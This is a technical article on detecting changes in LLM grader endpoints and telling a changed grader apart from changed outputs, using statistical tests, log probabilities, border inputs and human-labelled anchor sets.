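The model name returned with each verdict is only the provider's statement of what it ran, and it doesn't cover the serving stack. The one field OpenAI added for this purpose, system_fingerprint, is hard to use. It holds a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by repeatedly sending one prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each name returned many different codes, from 37 for a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to 223 for the plain name gpt-4.1, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies. An operator who treated every new code as a new grader would get constant alarms. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated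 and omits it from its newer interface.

Getting different answers to the same question doesn't prove that the model has changed, because an unchanged model can give different answers even at temperature 0. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities behind its replies kept fluctuating around steady averages.

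A test has to compare two batches of replies, one from the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) and one from a reference, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date. The tester computes one number for the distance between the batches. A common way to judge that number is a permutation test, which pools the replies, splits the pool at random many times and computes the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as far apart as the real batches, the tester concludes that something has changed, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

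### Comparing sampled answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages of text. They ask the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collect about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the batches is then

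*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(new, new) − 2 × *S*(reference, new),

where each *S* is the average similarity between continuations of the same prompt, taken from the two batches named. If the model has not changed, *D* is close to zero. It grows when continuations resemble their own batch more than the other one.

The researchers tried the test on open-weight models they had altered, by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it was much less able to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Hosted APIs often return plain text without token boundaries, so the test has to compare characters, which makes it less sensitive. It still detected every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters.

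The method needs only text, and an audit of one endpoint cost less than a dollar. Getting a reference to compare against is harder. The tester can run the published weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed grader, the reference has to be an earlier batch of outputs that the operator saved.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) ask the model for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and reduce each text to simple features, such as its word count or how positive its wording is. They compare the spread of each feature in two batches of texts with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the batches in the share of texts that fall below any given value. When they test several features at once, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) so that extra features don't add false alarms.

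Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts per batch, it nearly always revealed a three-point difference in the share of texts that came from a successor model. With 22,000, it usually revealed a two-point difference but never a one-point difference. Most of the models were OpenAI completion models that have since been withdrawn, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The method could also detect hidden instructions whose effects a reader of individual reviews would probably have missed. Adding a line to a Llama model's system prompt that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and told it to ignore this, lowered the average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews from 0.58 to 0.42. Calling it the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48.

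*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs far less text. It was designed for customers of resellers, who may suspect that they are paying for one model and getting a cheaper one. The method asks the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options over others, and these preferences differ between models. The test compares the answers to five such questions, across 250 requests, with a stored reference. It had high detection rates across 240 substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models for which the researchers calculated the price.

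### Tracking log probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token that could come next, but the reply normally contains only the token it picked. Some APIs also return log probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These hold much more information than the token alone, so Chauvin and colleagues can use a one-letter prompt and a one-token reply. They send "x" ten times, average each token's log probability, and do the same for the reference batch. They then measure the distance between the batches as the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and use a permutation test to judge whether it is too large to be chance.

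The TinyChange benchmark measures how small a change a method can detect by testing it on 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies have had 1 to 512 extra training steps, with one conversation per step. Others have had some of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The researchers who built TinyChange altered five open-weight models and scored each method by its AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

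| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of one test at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.0003 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $0.75 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $0.33 |

The costs are calculated from the token counts in the paper and cover both batches. The accuracy gap between the first two methods could be chance, since their margins of error overlap, but the first costs over two thousand times less. The first method could detect a single training step or the removal of one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing needed about half the weights to be removed. All three methods struggled to detect changes made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

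The main obstacle to this testing is limited access. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that resells many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for replies shorter than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used OpenRouter, though not when they used its own API.

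### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get close to this sensitivity from the reply text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. If the model gives the two tokens raw scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first at temperature *T* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)).

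Suppose that a prompt leads to token A or token B with 50% probability each at temperature 1, and that a small change to the model makes this 60/40. In *n* calls, the unchanged model returns A about 0.5*n* times, with a standard deviation of 0.5√*n*. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester raises the alarm when the count is more than 1.96 × 0.5√*n*, or 0.98√*n*, away from half. The changed model returns A about 0.6*n* times, with a standard deviation of 0.49√*n*. It sets off the alarm 95% of the time if its average lies 1.645 standard deviations past the limit:

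0.1*n* = 0.98√*n* + 1.645 × 0.49√*n*, so √*n* ≈ 17.9 and *n* ≈ 320.

This assumes the tester knows the old split was exactly 50/50. If the tester also has to estimate the old split from calls, each batch needs about 640.

A lower temperature makes the same change much easier to detect. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 means that the scores of A and B differ by 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). At temperature 0.05, the formula turns that difference into a 99.97% probability of A, while the unchanged model still splits 50/50. Eight calls are then enough, because the unchanged model gives eight identical replies only 0.8% of the time and the changed model does so 99.8% of the time. More generally, Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a tie becomes ever more sensitive to almost any small change in the weights, and a prompt with one clear favourite becomes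 useless as a test.

The researchers find exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur, and attribute them to rounding and to variation between identical calls. To find them, they send random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different replies. A prompt with a true 50/50 tie passes this test 75% of the time. They call five of the prompts they keep 50 times each for the reference and three times each at every later check. Even if the model has not changed, three calls to a 50/50 prompt give identical replies a quarter of the time, so they average the distance from the reference over all five prompts.

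Testing with border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, or about $0.00025 each. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached an AUC of 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs still reached an AUC of 0.87 on copies changed by a single training step.

The search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. An earlier search of 93 endpoints found one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. It also found one for Llama Guard 2, a moderation classifier from Meta, so the method can work on a dedicated grader. The method doesn't work where the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. It probably doesn't work on the newer hosted models that reject a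 custom temperature either.

| Method | Access needed | Calls per check | Cost per check | Small changes it detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Under $1 | Lower-precision weights |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Text | 11,000 or more full texts | Roughly $40 at GPT-4.1 prices | 3% of texts from another model |
| Choices from a short list | Text | 250 short answers | $0.003 to $0.048 | Another model from the same family |
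| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 10 single tokens | $0.0002 at GPT-4.1 prices | One training step |
| Border inputs | Text and a temperature near 0 | 15 single tokens | $0.00025 at GPT-4.1 prices | One training step |

### Changes on real endpoints

Gao and colleagues applied their test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four at Perplexity and three of the four at Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, and the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

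That kind of audit compares an endpoint with published weights once. To detect changes over time, Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for over four months in 2025. They reported a change only when the distance was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

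They found no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different system_fingerprint codes on that same snapshot. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that most changes in the fingerprint code have little effect on the model's output.

The border-input study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 from Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different and larger model. Nobody has confirmed the other seven, though two may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

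Changes in hardware can also trigger these tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and combines evidence across rounds. In December 2025 it detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. For the open-weight model Kimi K2, the monitor detected a change at DeepInfra in nearly every round in November 2025 and none at Moonshot, the model's developer. In controlled trials it detected a new model version or lower-precision weights in the next round, but it took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

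*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used two methods, one of them *Model Equality Testing*, to check unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one reseller, the text sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' text.

### What the tests can establish about a grader

None of these methods measures verdicts, and a real change in the model may leave every verdict the same. Suppose an update raises the probability that a grader answers "fail" on some output from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the rest of the probability is on "pass". The log probability of "fail" rises from −6.9 to −5.3, which a tracker would easily detect. At temperature 0 the verdict is still "pass", and at temperature 1 the grader answers "fail" on about four more calls in a thousand. When Gao and colleagues tested their distance on programming problems, it explained only about 39% of the variation in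 accuracy differences between endpoints, partly because two endpoints that both fail nearly every problem can fail in different ways.

Some changes that trigger an alarm don't involve the model's weights. Miao and colleagues found that a minor change to the configuration could make some models fail their test. *KBF* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Model Equality Testing. The test in *KBF* compares the model's most likely answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Changes in deployment flip these answers far less often. A less sensitive test may be better for a grader, since an operator has little use for an alarm each time the provider replaces a server.

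The opposite error, a pass when a filter has changed, is more dangerous. A test that sends "x" or asks for a random colour will never trigger a filter for violent content. If the provider starts refusing 2% of a moderation grader's inputs, or reroutes them to another model, the test will pass no matter how many calls it makes, because none of its prompts resembles those inputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

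Tests of a single token can also miss a change in reply length. The log probability study gives the example of a provider that makes its model less wordy at busy times, which would leave the first token unchanged. A change in length could badly affect a grader that writes an explanation before its verdict, since the explanation might become shorter or, if replies grew longer, hit the length limit.

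Operators can reduce these risks by testing with their own material. In the Llama audit, Fireworks AI's copy of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming problems and general instructions. Operators could run the full grading prompt on real outputs, including some that are likely to trigger filters, and count refusals as one of the possible replies. Outputs whose verdicts already flip between calls are natural border inputs, because "pass" and "fail" are nearly tied. Because of that near-tie, they will probably be the first to reveal a change, but they will also exaggerate its effect on ordinary outputs.

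The cheap tests are most useful for detecting changes between more expensive checks of verdicts. An operator might regrade an anchor set (fixed outputs with human labels) once a week and run border inputs every hour. If the hourly test detects a change on Tuesday night, the operator can regrade the anchor set on Wednesday and knows which batches to recheck. The alarm threshold has to be strict, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 438 times a year on an unchanged model. Intermittent faults would still be hard to catch. In the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, a check of 15 calls would have included two or three misrouted ones on average, and their replies might not have looked unusual.

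The tests are also worth running when an operator rents an open-weight grader or buys a closed one through a reseller, since a trusted reference exists in both cases. They add little for someone who grades one batch a month on a pinned snapshot from the model's own maker, because that person can regrade the anchor set with each batch and measure the verdicts directly. Someone who runs open weights on their own machines can compare file hashes and then needs to test only the serving software and hardware.

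## Telling a changed grader from changed outputs

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's replies met the written criteria last month and 62% do this month. The chatbot may have got worse, its users may be asking different questions, or the grader may have become stricter. The pass rate alone can't show which of these happened. Testing whether the grader's endpoint still serves the same model can't settle it either, because the endpoint may have changed without changing any verdicts.

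An anchor set can separate these causes because its outputs and human labels stay fixed, so a lasting shift in its scores has to come from the grader, including its prompt, settings and serving stack. If 120 of 200 anchors passed last month and 119 pass now, the fall in the chatbot's pass rate from 70% to 62% comes from a change in the replies or the questions. If only 104 anchors pass now, their pass rate has also fallen by eight points, and the grader probably accounts for the whole drop.

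Separating the causes matters most when failures are rare, because a tiny change in the grader can then look like a large change in the outputs. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a model to estimate each day what share of views go to posts that break a policy. If the true share is *θ*, and the grader flags a fraction *r* of the bad posts and a fraction *f* of the good ones, the measured share is

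*m* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

If *θ* is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the measured share is 0.19%, and about half of the flagged views are errors. If a new grader version raised *f* to 0.2%, the measured share would rise by more than half, to 0.29%, with no change in the posts.

When Pinterest's estimate jumps, staff regrade the same posts and send the flagged ones that most affect the estimate to policy experts before accepting the rise as real. Regrading alone reveals only random flips, because a permanently changed grader will repeat its new verdicts, so the expert review has to catch a lasting change. If the experts confirm that the grader is at fault, the team estimates *r* and *f* again, recovers the true share from (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*) and corrects the affected days.

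### Building an anchor set

A useful set needs borderline cases, because those verdicts change first, but it also needs clear passes and clear failures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set that Netflix built to check a grader of the short texts that explain its recommendations. People wrote examples of known failures, and a model generated texts close to the line between pass and fail for people to label. The rest were explanations that Netflix sampled from its generating system before fully connecting it to the live service. About 54% of the roughly 900 starting items were failures, far more than in real traffic. A set that copied real traffic would have contained too few failures to show whether the grader still caught them.

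Zhang and Yang found that random subsets of 16 to 24 of their 48 test items led to the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time for the Qwen and Gemma upgrades. These subsets kept the mix of clean, flawed and ordinary proposals. When they drew eight items without regard to the mix, 62% of the draws lacked either clean or flawed items, so they couldn't run the check, which compares the two. Detecting a small shift in severity takes many more items.

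The set needs both passing and failing outputs for each criterion in the rubric. An output that fails only one criterion is especially useful, because a changed verdict on it shows which criterion the grader now applies differently. The set should also span the full range of scores, and the operator should check this in the grader's scores as well as the human ones. Gemma 3 scored all 48 of Zhang and Yang's items between 6 and 8, although they had deliberately included good and bad proposals.

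*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set labeled by Pinterest's policy experts. Each label refers to one fixed version of the policy, and each edition of the set stays unchanged after publication, so the team can tell which standard an old label reflects. To find gaps, the team sorts images into 256 visual clusters and counts how many the set covers. A separate model then estimates how likely each new post is to belong to the existing set, and the experts label the posts with the lowest estimates, so their time goes to the kinds of post the set lacks.

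The operator should keep anchors out of any data used to tune the grader or its prompt. Otherwise the grader may do better on the anchors than on new outputs, and its results on them would no longer represent its ordinary behaviour. Netflix adds newly labelled explanations to its tuning data every week, so those items could not also serve as anchors. Public test items carry a similar risk because a later version of the grader may have been trained on them. Private outputs are safer, though an operator who sends them to a hosted grader still has to trust the provider's rules on data use.

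### Li's test for a changed grader

An operator who regrades anchors continually needs a rule for deciding when a shift is too large to be chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers one that allows a check after every anchor. The grader scores every anchor before monitoring begins. The software then sends the current grader one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary outputs.

Both the grader's score *y* and the human label *h* lie between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap between them is

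*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2.

The gap is 0.5 when the grader and the human agree, lower when the grader is stricter than the human and higher when it is more lenient. The baseline *q* is the average gap over the whole set at the start, so a grader that was always somewhat harsh does not set off an alarm. Each new anchor then gives a number called an e-value:

*e* = 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*).

The e-value is above 1 when the grader scores lower than the baseline predicts. The stake *λ* controls how strongly each anchor counts. Software has to set it before seeing the new score, using only earlier anchors, and can't let it exceed 1/(1 − *q*), because a larger stake could make the e-value negative. To look for a more lenient grader, Li reverses the subtraction to *g* − *q* and caps the stake at 1/*q*. (One sentence in the paper attaches the two directions to the wrong changes, but the formulas are clear.)

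The evidence for a change is the product of all the e-values so far. A rubric with *R* criteria has 2*R* products, one for each criterion and direction, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches

2*R*/*α*,

where *α* is the accepted risk of ever raising a false alarm.

A betting game shows why an operator may look at every step. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every anchor that the grader has become stricter. If the grader has not changed, the gap averages out at the baseline, so each bet is fair and the gambler neither gains nor loses money on average. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable. Suppose many such gamblers play and each quits on reaching 200 dollars. If more than one in 200 got there, the group would average more than a dollar each, which is impossible in a fair game where nobody can fall below zero. The chance of ever reaching 200 dollars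 is therefore at most 1 in 200, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks the balance. This is Ville's inequality. With one gambler for each direction on each of five criteria, there are ten in total, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 200 dollars is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

An ordinary significance test doesn't have this protection, because its 5% false-positive risk applies to a single look at the data and every further look adds risk. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, looking 100 times as the data came in produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. According to the review, a test that is valid at every step is usually less able to detect a real change than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance.

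### Deciding between the grader and the outputs

The anchors can't show whether the outputs have got worse, so Li runs a second monitor on the ordinary traffic. A cheap grader scores every output, and the main grader scores a random sample of them, 30% in the main experiments. This monitor also multiplies e-values, and it tests for a drop of more than 0.05 below the normal average on any criterion within any topic.

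A stricter grader also lowers these scores, so either a changed grader or changed outputs may have caused an alarm from the traffic monitor. Li's rule is to wait for *W* more outputs, the guard window, and see whether the anchor scores also trigger an alarm.

| Traffic monitor | Anchor test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm, or an alarm | Alarm, at most *W* outputs after any traffic alarm | Judge |
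| Alarm | No alarm within *W* outputs of it | System |

"Judge" means the grader changed. "System" means the outputs got worse, or the mix of questions changed in a way that lowered the scores. When both happen, the rule returns "judge", because scores from a changed grader are no longer reliable evidence about the outputs.

### How often to grade the anchors

For a rubric with five criteria and *α* = 0.05, the alarm level is 2 × 5/0.05 = 200. Suppose that a new version scores one criterion 0.10 lower on the scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling halves this, so the gap moves by 0.05. With *λ* = 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by about 1.05, and the alarm needs *n* anchors such that

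1.05ⁿ ≥ 200, so *n* ≥ ln 200/ln 1.05 ≈ 108.6.

The alarm therefore comes after about 109 anchors. With one anchor for every ten ordinary outputs, the grader scores about 1,090 ordinary outputs before the alarm. That takes under three hours at 10,000 outputs a day and about eleven days at 100 a day.

Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth of the evidence. Two anchors that multiply the evidence by 1.15 and 0.95 have an average factor of 1.05, but together they multiply it by 1.0925, less than the 1.1025 from two factors of 1.05. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1, the alarm takes about 120 anchors to go off. It may take longer in practice because Li's software bases the stake on past gaps, so the stake stays close to zero while the grader is steady and needs some anchors to grow after a change.

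The delay matters because the traffic monitor is collecting evidence at the same time. Over 1,090 outputs, it would collect about 327 scores from the stricter grader, three times the number of anchors. If the monitor raised an alarm after 600 outputs and the guard window were 300, the rule would wait until output 900, find no alarm from the anchors and return "system". The team might then withdraw a chatbot update that was working properly. With one anchor for every five outputs, the anchor test would finish by about output 545 and the verdict would be correct.

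Li describes this as a race that the anchors have to win against the traffic monitor. An operator can help the anchors by grading them more often, which costs money, or by widening the guard window, which only delays the verdict that the outputs have got worse. If the main grader scores every output, the traffic monitor gets more evidence, so the operator needs more frequent anchors or a wider window than Li used. A small service can grade anchors on a fixed schedule, since the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on how many ordinary outputs come between them.

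### What Li found

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated each reply on five criteria. The grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In each run, Li fed the monitors 1,200 replies and changed something after the 300th. Li used 200 anchors, made one anchor call for every five replies and set *α* = 0.1. Li repeated each condition 60 times with different random draws.

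In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original grader. Li calls this a version bump, but it also replaced a Pro model with one from the cheaper Flash line, as Google's redirect of Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The new grader was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.072 on any criterion. The anchor test caught the change in 60 of 60 runs, after a median of 498 replies, or about 100 anchors. Two of those alarms probably came before the change, since Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97%. All 60 runs reuse one set of replies and one pair of graders, so they show how reliably the test catches this change, not other upgrades.

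Detection depended heavily on the number of anchor calls. With 50 anchors and one call for every 20 replies, the test caught the same change in only 4 of 60 runs. No run wrongly returned "system", partly because the traffic monitor checks only for falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them.

The second test was harder. Li kept the original model but told it to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the average on four of the five criteria, by 0.043 to 0.152, and so could set off the traffic monitor. With a guard window of 300 replies, the verdicts were:

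| What Li changed | None | System | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Replies only | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Grader only | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Replies and grader | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The rule correctly identified the stricter prompt in 110 of the 120 runs that included it. With a window of 50 replies, the number of wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 29. The median delay was 370 replies, close to the 315 calculated above for a shift of 0.152 and Li's alarm level of 100. In 53 of the 110 runs with correct verdicts, the replies had also got worse, so an operator who only fixed the grader would have missed a real problem. The traffic monitor also failed to detect the worse replies in 17 of the 60 runs where the grader had not changed.

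Li repeated everything with the same settings on 1,498 summaries that people had rated on four criteria. The anchor test detected the move to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 50 of 60 runs. The stricter prompt lowered scores more here, by up to 0.23, and with the wide window the rule attributed the change correctly in all 120 runs. A separate experiment on the chatbot replies showed that using too few anchors can lead to the wrong verdict. After an artificial drop of 0.25, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 48 of 60 runs with a set of 50 anchors and one call for every 20 replies, but in none with the larger set.

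For comparison, Li ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. After every anchor, the rolling z-test compares the average of the most recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. Li calls it the default in industry but cites no survey. The Page–Hinkley test, from the 1950s, adds up departures from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which Li set using 60 unchanged streams.

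| Method, on the chatbot replies | False alarms on unchanged streams | Caught the new version | Caught the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's anchor test | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test was fast, with a median delay of 130 replies for the new version, but it raised too many false alarms for that speed to be of much use. In 16 of the 60 runs it raised the alarm before anything had changed, and an operator who got false alarms from three out of four unchanged streams would soon ignore it. On the summaries, the false-alarm rate was 67%.

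The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the main grader score every reply. The anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of this, and the traffic monitor accounted for the other 44 or so.

### A simpler test on 20 essays

Many operators know when the grader may have changed, because a provider has announced a new version or an identity test has raised an alarm. They can make a single comparison instead of monitoring continuously. *LLM Judges as Raters* tests this approach on its essay graders by scoring the same essays with the old and new versions and applying a paired t-test to the differences. Each score is the average of three calls.

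The test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of essays. Pairing removes the variation in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide a small shift. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%.

The fifth change, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it took about 100 essays. The standard deviations of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five pairs. Even at 47, the standard error with 20 essays is 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is 1.8 standard errors, below the 2.1 the test requires. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the same shift is four standard errors. An operator should therefore choose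 the number of anchors based on the smallest shift that would matter.

The audit also tested tracking agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, instead of average severity. This detected the largest shift, the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50. It was less sensitive than tracking average severity and didn't show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

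The paired test compares the grader's current scores with its stored earlier scores, so it needs no human labels. Unlike Li's test, it doesn't account for repeated testing. An operator who ran it every week at the 5% level would get two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged grader. Dividing the 5% by 52 would prevent most of these, but each test would then need more essays.

### Where anchors can mislead

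A wrong human label doesn't cause a false alarm in Li's test. The same label *h* appears in the baseline and in every later gap for that anchor, so on average it cancels, leaving half the difference between the grader's old and new scores. Inaccurate labels do make the gaps more variable and can delay a real alarm. Label errors matter more after the alarm, when the operator asks whether the new grader is better or worse than the old one. If the label on a borderline anchor is wrong, a grader that has started to judge it correctly will appear to have got worse.

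A noisy baseline is a bigger risk. Li treats the starting average as exact because the experiments reuse stored scores. A live grader can give different scores on different calls, so one pass over the anchors yields a slightly wrong baseline. Over a long enough run, even a small error would set off the alarm. Grading every anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

A test of the average gap could also miss much of a shift like Gemma's, which went in opposite directions for weak and strong proposals. Separate tests for weak, middling and strong anchors would expose it, but a rubric with five criteria would then need 30 products instead of ten, and the alarm level at *α* = 0.05 would rise from 200 to 600. In the worked example, reaching that level would take about 132 anchors from a single group, or nearly 400 if the draws were spread evenly over the three groups.

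The same difficulty arises when a grader changes on only one topic. Li pools the anchors from all topics, assuming that most changes affect all of them. If the grader becomes stricter by 0.10 on medical replies only, and these make up a tenth of the anchors, the average gap moves by 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the alarm takes about 1,060 anchors even before allowing for noise. If the set contains no medical replies, the alarm never goes off. The anchors would then appear to confirm that the grader had not changed, and the rule could return "system" when the grader had changed. An anchor set with no sensitive text would likewise miss a new filter that refuses or reroutes such text.

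Even a well-built anchor set becomes less representative as users ask new kinds of question and the chatbot writes in new ways. The shift measured on anchors may then be larger or smaller than the shift on live outputs. Zhang and Yang's fixed items overstated Gemma's average shift but understated the effect of GPT-5.5, which changed 12.5% of pass/fail decisions on those items and a third on the wider pool. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that the grader has changed than for estimating how many current verdicts the change affects.

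Li recommends periodically refreshing the anchors and computing a new baseline. The grader should first be checked against the old anchors to confirm that it hasn't changed, because otherwise the new baseline will include any shift that has already happened. Running the old and new sets side by side for a while guards against this.

Netflix deals with ageing by having people label about 300 fresh explanations every week during its tests. The sample includes explanations the grader passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority decides the label. Kong and colleagues then score the grader and each rater against that majority, and raise an alert if the grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. In a difficult week the raters disagree more, which loosens the limit. With as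 few as three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the limit also moves by chance. The grader stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the response to an alert has not yet been tested live.

Fresh human labels also help separate the two causes. If people fail more of this week's outputs than last month's, the outputs have got worse, regardless of the grader's scores. If people pass as many as before but the grader passes fewer, either the grader has changed or it is misjudging a new kind of output. The fixed anchors can help distinguish these.

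## Replacing a grader: what to test and how to treat thresholds and old scores

Few teams appear to test a new model before they depend on it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched code changes on GitHub to the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. It estimated that 82% of the moves away from a retired model came after its shutdown date. Most developers only swapped one model name for another. Only 8% of the changes altered a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests for things an update might break). The sample covers applications of every kind, and developers may test without recording it, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people replace graders.

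An operator who still has both graders running, and an anchor set with human labels, can do much better.

### Checking the replies first

Some replacement graders fail for reasons unrelated to their judgement. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran small preliminary tests on five graders from three providers, some of them using 30 invented items that were clearly good or clearly bad. Claude Opus 5.5 used so much of a 64-token limit on reasoning that 9 of 90 replies were cut off. Google's batch service ignored the specified reply format in all 20 test requests, although the same setting worked for ordinary requests. Plain numerical scores were returned correctly, so a test that asked only for scores would have missed the fault.

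Han and Kim also found that two graders applied one HealthBench criterion in reverse. A reply meets the criterion only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. They tested a reply that consisted only of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanation correctly stated that the reply failed, but its verdict was "met". With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends in place of HealthBench's current grader, also passed the reply. Han and Kim raised Luna's reasoning by one step before using it.

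An operator can run similar tests in about an hour, using one obvious pass and one obvious failure per criterion in every reply format the pipeline uses. The operator should also check what the software does when a model call fails. Kim found an application that identified every dog as a golden retriever because its error handling turned a retired model's error message into a fixed answer.

### The 200-call audit

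Zhang and Yang propose a sequence of tests for the verdicts themselves. Both versions of the grader grade the same anchors more than once. With 48 anchors and two passes per version, that takes 192 calls, close to Zhang and Yang's figure of 200. The operator then checks for a loss of resolution, a change of order and a change of origin, in that sequence, and acts on the first one found.

| Question | Cut-off | Action |
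|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than 50% of outputs get the same score, or the gap between clean and flawed outputs is below 0.30 SD | Withhold the new grader |
| Have ranks moved beyond noise? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree on a rerun | Rescore with the new grader, or keep the old one |
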